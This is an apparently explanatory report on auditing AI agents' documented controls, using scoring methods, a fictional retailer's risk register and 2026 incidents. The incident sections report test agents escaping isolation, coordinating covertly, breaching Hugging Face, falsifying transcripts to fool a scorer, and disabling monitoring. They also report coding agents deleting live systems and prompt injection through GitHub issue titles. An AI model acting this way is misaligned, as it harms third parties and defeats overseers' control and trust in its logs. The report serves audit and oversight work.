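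The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The average in 2024 was 58, so transparency appears to have fallen sharply. Part of the drop may come from changes in measurement, because Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

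A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into answering. Companies that prepared their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher than the six whose information Wan and colleagues had to gather themselves. A low score may therefore mean that a company withholds information or that it declined to prepare a report.

A transparency score depends on the questions asked, so a buyer can learn very little from it without reading them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules of the EU AI Act. The average was 64% of the maximum, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models earned 31 points out of 42, or 74%. In the Transparency Index, OpenAI belongs to a middle group that averages 36 out of 100. The two assessments examined different models, and *MÖVE* doesn't cover many of the subjects on which companies are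 most secretive in the Transparency Index, such as which businesses use a model.

A reader can learn little about a support agent from either score. IBM's score of 95 is a good reason to expect clear answers about an IBM model, but it isn't evidence that an agent running on that model has a refund limit.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but in more detail. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting these tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. For example, a report should state the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how many questions the test had, how uncertain the result is, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test. A clear description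 of a poor test can therefore score well, though it also makes the test's weakness easy to spot.

The scale has three levels. A report "partially satisfies" a criterion if it contains every element on a defined minimum list, and "satisfies" it if it also contains all or most of a longer list. This makes it harder to earn full credit with a single vague sentence.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have disproved the conclusion. Reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria than the three reports did together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report, for example, met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, counting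 partial credit. These companies were among the most open at the time, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had been improving, so the results are a poor guide to reports from late 2026.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement that they meet the standard. The retailer could do the same for its alert thresholds, which it can't safely publish. An auditor would confirm that each alert has a threshold and that staff have tested it. A reader could then count the entry as filled.

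### Do two readers give the same score?

Completeness scores involve judgement, so two careful readers may disagree. In the Index, Staufer and colleagues resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields through discussion. That rate, under 3%, probably understates how much two people would differ if they scored independently, because a reviewer who starts with a colleague's answer is likely to accept it unless it looks wrong.

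Reed and colleagues had two analysts score each criterion separately for most of the tests they examined. All three authors then discussed the differences and settled the few that remained by majority vote. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The companies could comment before the scores were final. The paper gives reasons for each score but not how often the analysts disagreed, although STREAM's criteria for developers include stating how well human graders agree. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable observers could reach different scores with the same criteria.

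A percentage of matching scores is a poor measure of agreement because some matches happen by chance. Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two auditors each decide which of the retailer's 12 risks have complete documentation. Both accept three, both reject seven, and each accepts one that the other rejects. They agree on 10 of 12, or 83%, so the observed disagreement is 0.17. Drawing pairs of scores at random from all 24 would give a disagreement of 0.46, so alpha is 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.64.

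That is probably too low to base a decision on. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when a score is used to decide whether a system may be deployed or complies with a rule. Neither threshold is an established standard, but a higher bar for decisions with consequences is sensible.

Alpha can also mislead when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *AgentStripes* (2026), a model for rating the maturity of agents, three judges rated whether each agent's instructions were explicit and had an owner. They gave the same rating 75 times out of 76, yet alpha was 0.00. When only one rating differs, pairing the ratings at random would produce exactly as much disagreement as there was between the judges, so the data cannot show whether they would recognise a bad case. Alpha was 0.95 for ratings of whether developers had specified a tool's inputs,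 which varied more. *AgentStripes* marks items with an alpha below 0.667 as experimental, and other scorecards could do the same.

The best way to help auditors agree on a document's score is to define the scores clearly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what developers publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning, uses a scale from 1 to 5 but defines only the two ends. It acknowledges that the scores in between reflect the authors' judgement. With such a scale, one careful auditor could give a document a 2 and another could give it a 4.

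### A test with seven criteria

A reader can avoid this problem by counting how many items pass each of the seven criteria in the test below. Each criterion scores 0 if fewer than half of its items pass, 1 if at least half but not all pass, and 2 if all pass. The last two columns give invented results for the retailer, whose documents an auditor reads in early December 2026.

| Criterion | What the reader counts | Support agent | Score |
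|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Risks on the reader's own list that have a register entry | 9 of 12 | 1 |
| Specificity | Claims about controls that some observation could prove false | 16 of 20 | 1 |
| Traceability | Risks that lead to a control, an alert, a runbook step and a recent test | 3 of 12 | 0 |
| Evidence | Risks with a result from the live settings, including the number of cases and failures | 5 of 12 | 0 |
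| Ownership | Risks with one named owner who can change or stop the activity | 8 of 12 | 1 |
| Currency | Risks with an unexpired entry that someone has reviewed since the last change to the model, tools or permissions | 8 of 12 | 1 |
| Consistency | Facts in more than one document that agree | 8 of 10 | 1 |

The auditor has to write her own list of risks before opening the register, or she will tend to look only for what the retailer has already thought of. For each of the agent's tools, she can ask how an attacker, an honest mistake, a supplier or a technical fault could make it do harm. She can then add a few more risks from past incidents at other companies.

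Here, a test is "recent" if staff ran it within the past six months on the current version of the agent, and either passed it or passed a repeat after fixing the problem. The rule for evidence is looser, since a published failure also counts.

### Twelve risks, three complete chains

The retailer's register has grown from six entries to nine since October. The auditor's list has three more risks that no entry covers.

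| Risk | Control | Alert | Runbook step | Recent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text triggers a refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new model from the supplier is easier to mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals the agent's payment key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reply leaks a customer's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A delivery note contains instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
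| The agent can look up every order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thousands of emails arrive at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The agent misreads an honest email | Yes | No | No | No |
| A customer lies about damaged goods | Yes | No | No | No |
| An attachment contains instructions | No | No | No | No |
| A reply promises something the retailer doesn't offer | No | No | No | No |
| The agent pays twice after an outage | No | No | No | No |
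| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

Nine of the 12 risks have a named control. Seven of those nine have an alert, five of those seven have a runbook step, and three of those five have a recent test. The losses at each stage look moderate:

9/12 × 7/9 × 5/7 × 3/5 = 3/12 = 25%

Between 60% and 78% of the risks that reach each stage pass through it, but only a quarter of all the risks pass through all four. An auditor who instead counted filled cells would find 24 out of 48 and report that the documentation was half complete.

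The retailer's staff could read any one of these documents and notice nothing wrong. All nine entries in the register have a control. The alert list has seven rules, and the telemetry contains the fields each rule needs. The five runbooks have owners and time limits, and the test log records three recent passes. The gaps appear only when someone checks all the documents against the same list of risks.

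The table also shows that testing the leak of addresses should come first. That test would raise the result from 25% to 4 out of 12, or 33%, while writing runbooks for the two risks that lack them would leave it at 25%, because neither has a test. The missing test is also the more serious gap, since a leaked address is irreversible and the register's estimate of 18 leaks a year is untested. The delivery note needs another test too, because the engineer's search missed the planted note in the drill and nobody has repeated the drill since the retailer changed the search.

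The number of complete chains can also fall without anyone editing a document. If the retailer switches to a new model before repeating its injection tests, the row for hidden text no longer has a recent test, and only two of the 12 chains remain complete.

To check consistency, the auditor compared ten facts that appear in more than one document, such as the refund limit, the model version and the people who may stop the agent. Two did not match. The policy's absolute promise about text in emails still conflicts with the test results in the system card. And according to the card, the engineer on duty switches off refunds within a minute, but the runbook allows five minutes and the drill took 22. Checking any one document against a checklist would not have revealed the differences between these three times.

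The entry for leaked addresses is out of date because it expired on November 30 and nobody renewed it. The entry for a flood of emails names the IT department as its owner, so no single person is responsible for it.

The seven scores add up to 5 out of 14, but the auditor should publish all seven rather than only the total. A company with clear, consistent documents that contain almost no evidence could also reach 5, by scoring 2 for specificity, 2 for consistency and 1 for ownership. For an agent that can pay out money, a buyer could reasonably insist on at least 1 each for traceability and evidence, whatever the total.

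A buyer who can't read the register can ask the retailer for the five numbers: 12 risks, 9 controls, 7 alerts, 5 runbook steps and 3 tests. An attacker would learn almost nothing from them, because they don't show which risks lack a control. The buyer would still have to check whether the numbers are true.

### How scoring invites box-ticking

Once a score affects sales or reputation, companies have a reason to raise it by the easiest means. The retailer could split the risk of hidden text into three entries, for late, lost and misdirected parcels, and give all three the same control, alert, runbook and test. It would then have 5 complete chains out of 14, or 36%, without making anything safer. Deleting the three risks that have no control would also raise the share, to 3 out of 9, or 33%. A team short of time might write a runbook that nobody can follow, just to fill the column.

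Abandoning scores would also have a drawback, because some companies respond to them by publishing more. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers submitted reports on the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues later reported that the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each, including the computing power behind some leading models. Some of this information was easy to disclose, such as one company's statement that it used no human labour to create its training data. The lower scores a year later suggest that such gains need continued pressure.

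The auditor writes her own list of risks so that nobody gains by splitting or deleting entries in the risk register. Requiring evidence for every score also helps. *Silent Updates* links each score to the document that supports it, so anyone can check it. The auditor could also choose two risks at random and ask for the actual alert, the runbook page and the test record. If a quarter of the 24 "yes" cells were false, checking ten at random would find at least one false cell about 98% of the time.

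Another option is to show how much of the expected information a developer has reported, without giving a letter grade, pass mark or ranking. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for presenting the results of AI evaluations, does this. With no threshold to reach, a company has less reason to fill the last few fields with worthless information. But it may also feel less pressure to fill them at all, since a list of blanks is less embarrassing than a low public ranking.

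The choice depends on who is reading. Rankings suit a public index, which is meant to push reluctant companies to disclose more. The retailer's managers already have full access and only need to know what to fix, so they would do better with the table of 12 risks and no total. They should also make sure that staff can write "no" in the table without being penalized. If the head of customer support gets a worse review because a test failed, some of the "yes" entries in next year's table may be false.

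## What did the incidents of 2026 show about documented controls?

A "yes" in a table of controls can be wrong even when everyone who filled it in was honest. In 2026, several companies discovered that a control they relied on did not work as they had described it, in some cases weeks or months after the first warning. OpenAI's case has the fullest public record. In July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

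OpenAI was running these agents to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, and no customer was using them. For the test, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, and the agents ran without the standing instructions and automated reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a deployed support agent would attack a stranger's systems. It is better evidence about how people respond when a documented control fails, because any company that runs agents has to read alerts and decide whether to stop and when to restart.

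### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI's technical report describes how the control was meant to work. Each test ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, with no direct access to the internet. Agents that needed software packages got them from Artifactory, a store inside OpenAI's research network. The controls were supposed to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and let staff see what a model did on the network, so OpenAI had foreseen the risk. But many containers used the same store with the same credentials, so agents in separate tests could make contact through it.

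Agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes in the store since May 12, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The risk register should have changed the decision to accept the risk. If its entry on isolated tests had listed any confirmed internet access as a review trigger, that acceptance would have ended the day the team saw the access.

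On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The monitoring had worked and the responders had identified the source correctly, but an alert from an authorised hacking test is probably easy to dismiss. The runbook should have required staff to stop any test whose agents communicate across containers, whatever the test is for. Stopping would have done little harm, since OpenAI could have run the test again.

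Outsiders don't know why OpenAI's staff decided as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have had no rule to follow, misread one, or lacked the authority to stop the test, and each problem needs a different fix.

Heavy agent activity made the store unavailable late on July 4. While investigating on July 5, responders found that agents had held administrator access since June 26. Staff contained the incident well by taking the store offline, saving its contents and revoking the agents' credentials. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They should have been able to learn this from an incident log that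 linked the two alerts.

On July 7, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on a rebuilt store. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store had failed, but at 00:06 UTC on July 8 an agent reached an outside website. Later that day, agents set up a new message board using a method the repair had not blocked. The recovery section of a runbook should have required a harder test before restarting. Three failed attempts are poor evidence that a repair worked, for the same reason that one clean rerun of a malicious email is poor evidence. OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents, and a small, closely watched batch would have been a safer first stage.

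The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. About 700 agents took part, ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A runbook could have included a step to search outbound traffic whenever a company connected with a test reports an attack. The need for that step is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI had repaired a serious failure in its test environment less than two weeks before.

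At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the store. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. By the time responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, the agents had also taken full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. A runbook with a time limit for the first containment step, such as the retailer's five-minute limit, might have prevented most of this.

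On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day, July 21. That was about as fast as a security policy could require once the connection was known, but it was 24 days after the June 27 alert.

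The shutdown also exposed a gap in OpenAI's records. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version that was still in use. CoSAI advises keeping a list of every model in use, which staff need when they have to switch them all off.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the one test on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, because agents in other tests had access to the same store. OpenAI probably would have prevented it by treating the message board as a failure of isolation and closing the store to all tests until engineers had fixed the isolation.

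### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- Its filters would have flagged the high-risk output from these tests.
- With the instructions and harness of Codex, its coding agent, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its former level.
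- An automated reviewer, which checks actions that need special permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

The result for the filters is the least informative. OpenAI turned them off because the test would be impossible with them on. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to write attacks, so a filter that flags attacks would flag an agent doing its assigned task as well as one that had escaped. METR did not assess the safeguards, but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

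The drop to below 1% is more impressive, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and writes only that the rate "can" fall this far. The number of agents also matters. About 1,200 joined the main message board during the incident, so a hundredfold drop in participation would still have left about a dozen. They might have achieved far less, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, but a single agent had set up the board.

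Of the three safeguards, the automated reviewer is closest to what a customer would want, because it checks each action before the agent takes it. OpenAI tested the reviewer on runs it already knew were dangerous, and does not report how many runs it used or how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI "recommends" the reviewer to Codex customers, so a buyer can't assume it is on. The retailer should ask which of the three safeguards its own agent would have, because an agent with a different harness and instructions may have none of them.

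OpenAI says its newer monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But a page would not have guaranteed that staff acted. An alert reached staff on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue.

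### Transcripts that agents had altered

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

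All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning shows they were trying to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating. METR found no sign that they meant to deceive human investigators. But the true share is probably above 7%, because METR's automated search missed at least one known case and METR could not rule out subtler changes.

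OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record from the one METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so neither report resolves the difference.

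Investigators should therefore treat a log that an agent can influence as the agent's own account of what it did, and compare it with a record the agent can't alter. The retailer can match every refund in the agent's log against the payment provider's list, and raise an alert if an amount differs or an entry appears in only one. The retailer's support agent has no command line, so it would have much more trouble falsifying a log than OpenAI's test agents did. Falsified logs are a more realistic concern with a coding agent that controls its own computer.

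The incident also shows why a runbook should record when each piece of evidence was copied. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to systems that stored it. METR saw no successful deletions and thinks them unlikely, but it can't rule out changes made on the last day. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a container had reset.

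The agents' written reasoning was useful here because they tried to disguise their actions but not their thoughts. It may be less useful if later models learn to hide their reasoning too, and there is already some evidence that monitoring can fail in other ways. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

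Safety filters may also stop investigators from using AI tools. METR needed AI to read so much material, but the safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered until OpenAI removed them. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from its own response. In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*, it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, so that safety filters don't lock them out and stolen credentials don't leave the company. The retailer could do the same, or make sure that its security supplier has.

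Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts had a drawback, because it was one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting malicious code under an innocent description. METR did not catch the model lying, but acknowledges that it might not have noticed.

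### OpenAI's new rules for responders

OpenAI plans to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident-response plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. Examples of these behaviours include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. Staff had seen both by June 27. The protocol will also specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart.

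The most concrete change is to alerts from the systems that monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to page somebody at any hour for the most severe cases. Anyone paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building software to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

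The 30-minute rule reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had found enough reason to stop it. If it had applied on July 19, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, assuming 30 minutes for the notice and 30 for the decision. That was an hour and 40 minutes before agents had read the stored secrets. But the July 19 alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only for its reasoning monitors, so the rule would need to cover alerts from both.

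The rule will also be hard to follow if false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they would with the retailer's injection classifier. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Much of the rest of the plan is still in development, including a tool to stop every test of a given kind across the company. OpenAI also promises regular automated tests of whether controls work, which would do more than any new document to expose a control that exists only on paper.

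### Three shorter cases

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure with a simpler cause. Its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that staff had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the incidents dated back to April, and that malicious software published by one model had run on 15 systems. Sabin notes that Meta has also admitted its models hacked real systems during tests.

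Anthropic discovered the breaches only through its large retrospective review. Staff reading a small sample of transcripts could easily have missed all three. The underlying fault was much easier to detect, because an attempt to open an outside website from inside the test environment would probably have succeeded. A register that recorded the date and result of the last such attempt would have made a missing test obvious.

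The second case concerns Australian government websites. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a claim by California's attorney general that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from these sites in June 2026. In October an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified affected organisations. If the Australian authorities were among them, they may have waited up to about four months to be told. The runbook needs a deadline for telling outsiders about harm to their systems, counted from when staff first have good reason to suspect it. Without one, a company can finish its investigation before warning the affected organisation, which delays steps such as replacing passwords.

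California sued OpenAI on November 16, and no court has ruled on the allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escaping agents despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Among other claims, the state alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, and it seeks $2,500 per violation on that claim. A company that advertises "constant oversight" may therefore have to defend the phrase in court against its own alert records. The retailer could more easily defend a statement such as "automated checks cover every refund but not every reply".

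The third case is closer to the retailer's situation because a deployed agent read messages from strangers. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports posted on its GitHub page. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that anyone with a GitHub account could hide instructions in a report's title and make the agent run commands. The agent had permission only to read Cline's code and write to the reports. But it shared temporary storage with another automated process, which held the keys for publishing Cline's software, so an attacker could use the agent to reach that process.

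A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing for 39 days, until he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes, which suggests that the delay had little to do with how hard the flaw was to fix. Cline has since begun to write a disclosure process with set response times. If Cline had committed to acknowledging every report within three working days and made a named person responsible, somebody would probably have noticed the flaw in early January.

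Staff also tried to cancel the publishing keys on February 9, but they deleted the wrong one. They checked a management page that showed no active keys, not realising that it omitted the exposed key. On February 17 somebody used the exposed key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours. The damage was small because the only change was that it also installed a harmless program. Cline now tests whether a cancelled key still works instead of relying on the management page. The retailer's runbook should include a similar test, in which the agent's payment key is used to attempt a refund on a dummy order after the engineer suspends it.

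### When the harm is the first signal

In two other incidents with coding agents, the organisations had no warning to act on. One was in December 2025, when Amazon's cloud business had an outage after engineers let its Kiro agent make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it an extremely limited event and blames an employee's misconfigured access rather than AI.

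For documentation, the permissions matter more than the argument over blame. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the engineer had broader permissions than expected, the agent reportedly had the same ones, and nobody needed a colleague's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An accurate record would have listed what the agent could do under that engineer's account, because a description of Kiro or a general rule about approvals would not show this.

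PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database and its backups in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* summarises the founder's account, in which a coding agent deleted both with a single command to the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. A register that listed "backups" as the control would have been accurate but misleading, because the same command could destroy both the data and the backups. The retailer's refund check had a milder form of this problem, since it tended to fail in the cases where the model had already failed.

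| Incident | Documented control | Actual state | First signal | Delay | Missing document entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolated tests with no direct internet access | Agents shared a store and reached the internet through it | Internal team's observation in late May | About eight weeks until the shutdown on July 19 | Register: any internet access ends acceptance of the risk. Runbook: stop first |
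| Anthropic's evaluations | Tests separated from real systems | Misconfigured, with internet access | Retrospective review | Up to about four months from the earliest breach to disclosure | Register: date and result of the last isolation test |
| Australian government websites | "Strict controls", according to California's complaint | Models allegedly accessed non-public data | Not public | Up to about four months before notice | Runbook: deadline for telling affected outsiders |
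| Cline | Agent with limited permissions; later, cancelled keys | Strangers could steer the agent; one key still worked | Researcher's report on January 1 | 39 days to act, then eight until misuse | Policy: response time for reports. Runbook: try each cancelled key |
| Amazon's Kiro | Agent asks first; a colleague normally approves | Broader permissions and no second approval | The outage | No earlier warning reported | System card: the agent's actual permissions in each account |
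| PocketOS | Backups | One command could delete data and backups | The outage | No earlier warning reported | Register: what could disable the control and the system together |

At OpenAI and Cline, somebody had correctly described the problem weeks before the worst harm, so better monitoring would have helped least there. Both companies needed a document telling whoever received the warning what to do and by when. At Amazon and PocketOS, a faster response could not have prevented the first damage, so only testing the permissions or backups beforehand would have helped.

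## How can outsiders check that the documented controls are the real ones?

Cline's staff could have tried the exposed publishing key and found that it still worked. Customers, researchers and auditors outside the company can rarely run such a test, so what they learn about a control depends on their access.

Outsiders also need to distinguish whether a control exists from whether it has worked over time. An auditor who sees a $200 refund limit in the payment service's settings knows that the limit exists today. If she can show that it held for every refund since March, she has evidence of operating effectiveness, meaning that the control worked over a period as well as being well designed.

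Outsiders with more access usually get better evidence, but the company also tends to have more say over what they may publish. A customer who notices a flaw in a retailer's email can tell anyone about it, while researchers who work inside a company have to negotiate what they can disclose.

### Comparing documents

Anyone can compare a supplier's system card with its product manual, release notes, terms of service and earlier versions of the card. If the card says an agent has no memory but the manual explains how to edit its memories, one of them is wrong or out of date. If the release notes announce a new model and the card still names the old one, the card's test results are for a model that customers no longer get.

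Agreement between two documents is much weaker evidence, because one team may have written both from the same mistaken belief. Readers also can't compare a public document with one the company keeps private. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but no comparison of public documents would have shown how close to 2 that estimate was.

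### Testing from an ordinary account

A customer of the retailer can check a few controls by writing to the support agent. If she asks whether she is dealing with a person, the reply should identify the agent as automated. If a $150 refund took a few seconds and a $250 refund she is owed takes three hours, a member of staff may have approved the larger one, but she can't rule out a queue or a timer as the cause of the delay.

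She could also send an email with a hidden instruction telling the agent to include the word "marigold" in its reply. If the word appears, the agent has followed hidden text without anyone losing money. She should read the retailer's terms and vulnerability-disclosure policy first, since they may forbid even harmless injections. A positive result wouldn't show that the agent would also follow a hidden request for a refund, because a model may follow a harmless request more readily.

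A single failed test from an ordinary account can disprove an absolute promise, but successful tests provide little evidence about the controls behind the agent. The customer can't see whether her email raised an alert, whether anyone read it, or whether the retailer kept a log. The retailer might also have blocked her address after the third odd email, in which case her later results would reflect the block rather than the agent's behavior.

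### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose a tester has the retailer's permission to run 300 injection attempts, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher, so the tester can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

For n clean tests, the highest rate that remains plausible is

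p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the rule of thumb for results of zero. Applied to the retailer's 365 injection attempts a year, it gives the following limits:

| Clean tests | Highest plausible success rate | Successes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 |
| 100 | 3% | 11 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

If all 300 attempted attacks fail in testing, up to about 3.7 successful attacks a year are still plausible. If one of the 300 succeeds, the upper limit rises to nearly six a year, or about 1.6% of attempts.

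The number of tests needed depends on the harm. The head of customer support accepts up to 20 wrongful refunds a year, or 5.5% of 365 attempts. About 55 tests without a failure would support a claim that the rate is within that limit. The tester would need about 1,100 to support a claim of no more than one leaked address a year.

These limits hold only if the tests resemble real attacks. Suppose one attack in ten arrives in an attachment, and 30% of those succeed. The retailer would suffer about 11 successful attacks a year even if its agent resisted every instruction in the body of an email, and 300 tests without attachments would not reveal the problem.

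Sampling can also check a document against the system it describes. According to the retailer's register, about 4% of attempts succeed (14.6 of 365). A tester who makes 300 similar attempts should see about 12 successes. If she sees none, the register is wrong, the agent has improved, or her attacks were too easy to block.

### Certificates

Many buyers rely on an auditor's report instead of running tests. The most common kind in American business software is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Suppliers often display SOC 2 as a badge, although the audit produces a report, not a certificate. An accredited body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

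| | What the auditor examines | Period | What stays open for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the design of the controls is suitable | One date | Whether the controls worked on any other day |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design, and whether the controls worked | Often 6 or 12 months | Systems outside the audit; changes since it ended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Whether the agent resists hidden instructions |

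If staff must approve refunds above $200, an auditor writing a Type 1 report might confirm that the approval step is in place on October 1. For a Type 2 report, she might pick 25 large refunds from the past six months and look for an approver's name on each. This is much better evidence, but finding approvals on all 25 rules out only failure rates above about 11%. Because software enforces this limit, she can learn more by reading the rule, submitting a $201 test refund without approval, and checking who changed the rule during those six months.

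A buyer should read the whole Type 2 report, not just the auditor's opinion at the front. The description of the system shows whether the audit covered the agent. The auditor lists exceptions, which are the tests that failed. The report may exclude suppliers, possibly including the company that runs the agent's model. It may also list controls that the auditor assumes the customer operates. For example, an agent platform can have an excellent report that assumes every customer sets its own refund limit. The platform's audit would then give no protection to a retailer that never set one.

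An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that the certified company requires someone to assess AI risks and review the assessments. It would give the retailer reason to expect that its supplier keeps a risk register, but it would not show whether the entries are correct, because the standard covers how a company manages AI and sets no pass mark for a particular agent.

### Commissioned tests and reviews

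A company can hire outsiders to test the agent or to examine how the company's own staff tested it. These outsiders can work with the live settings and make thousands of attempts without breaking the terms of use, but the company usually decides what the work covers.

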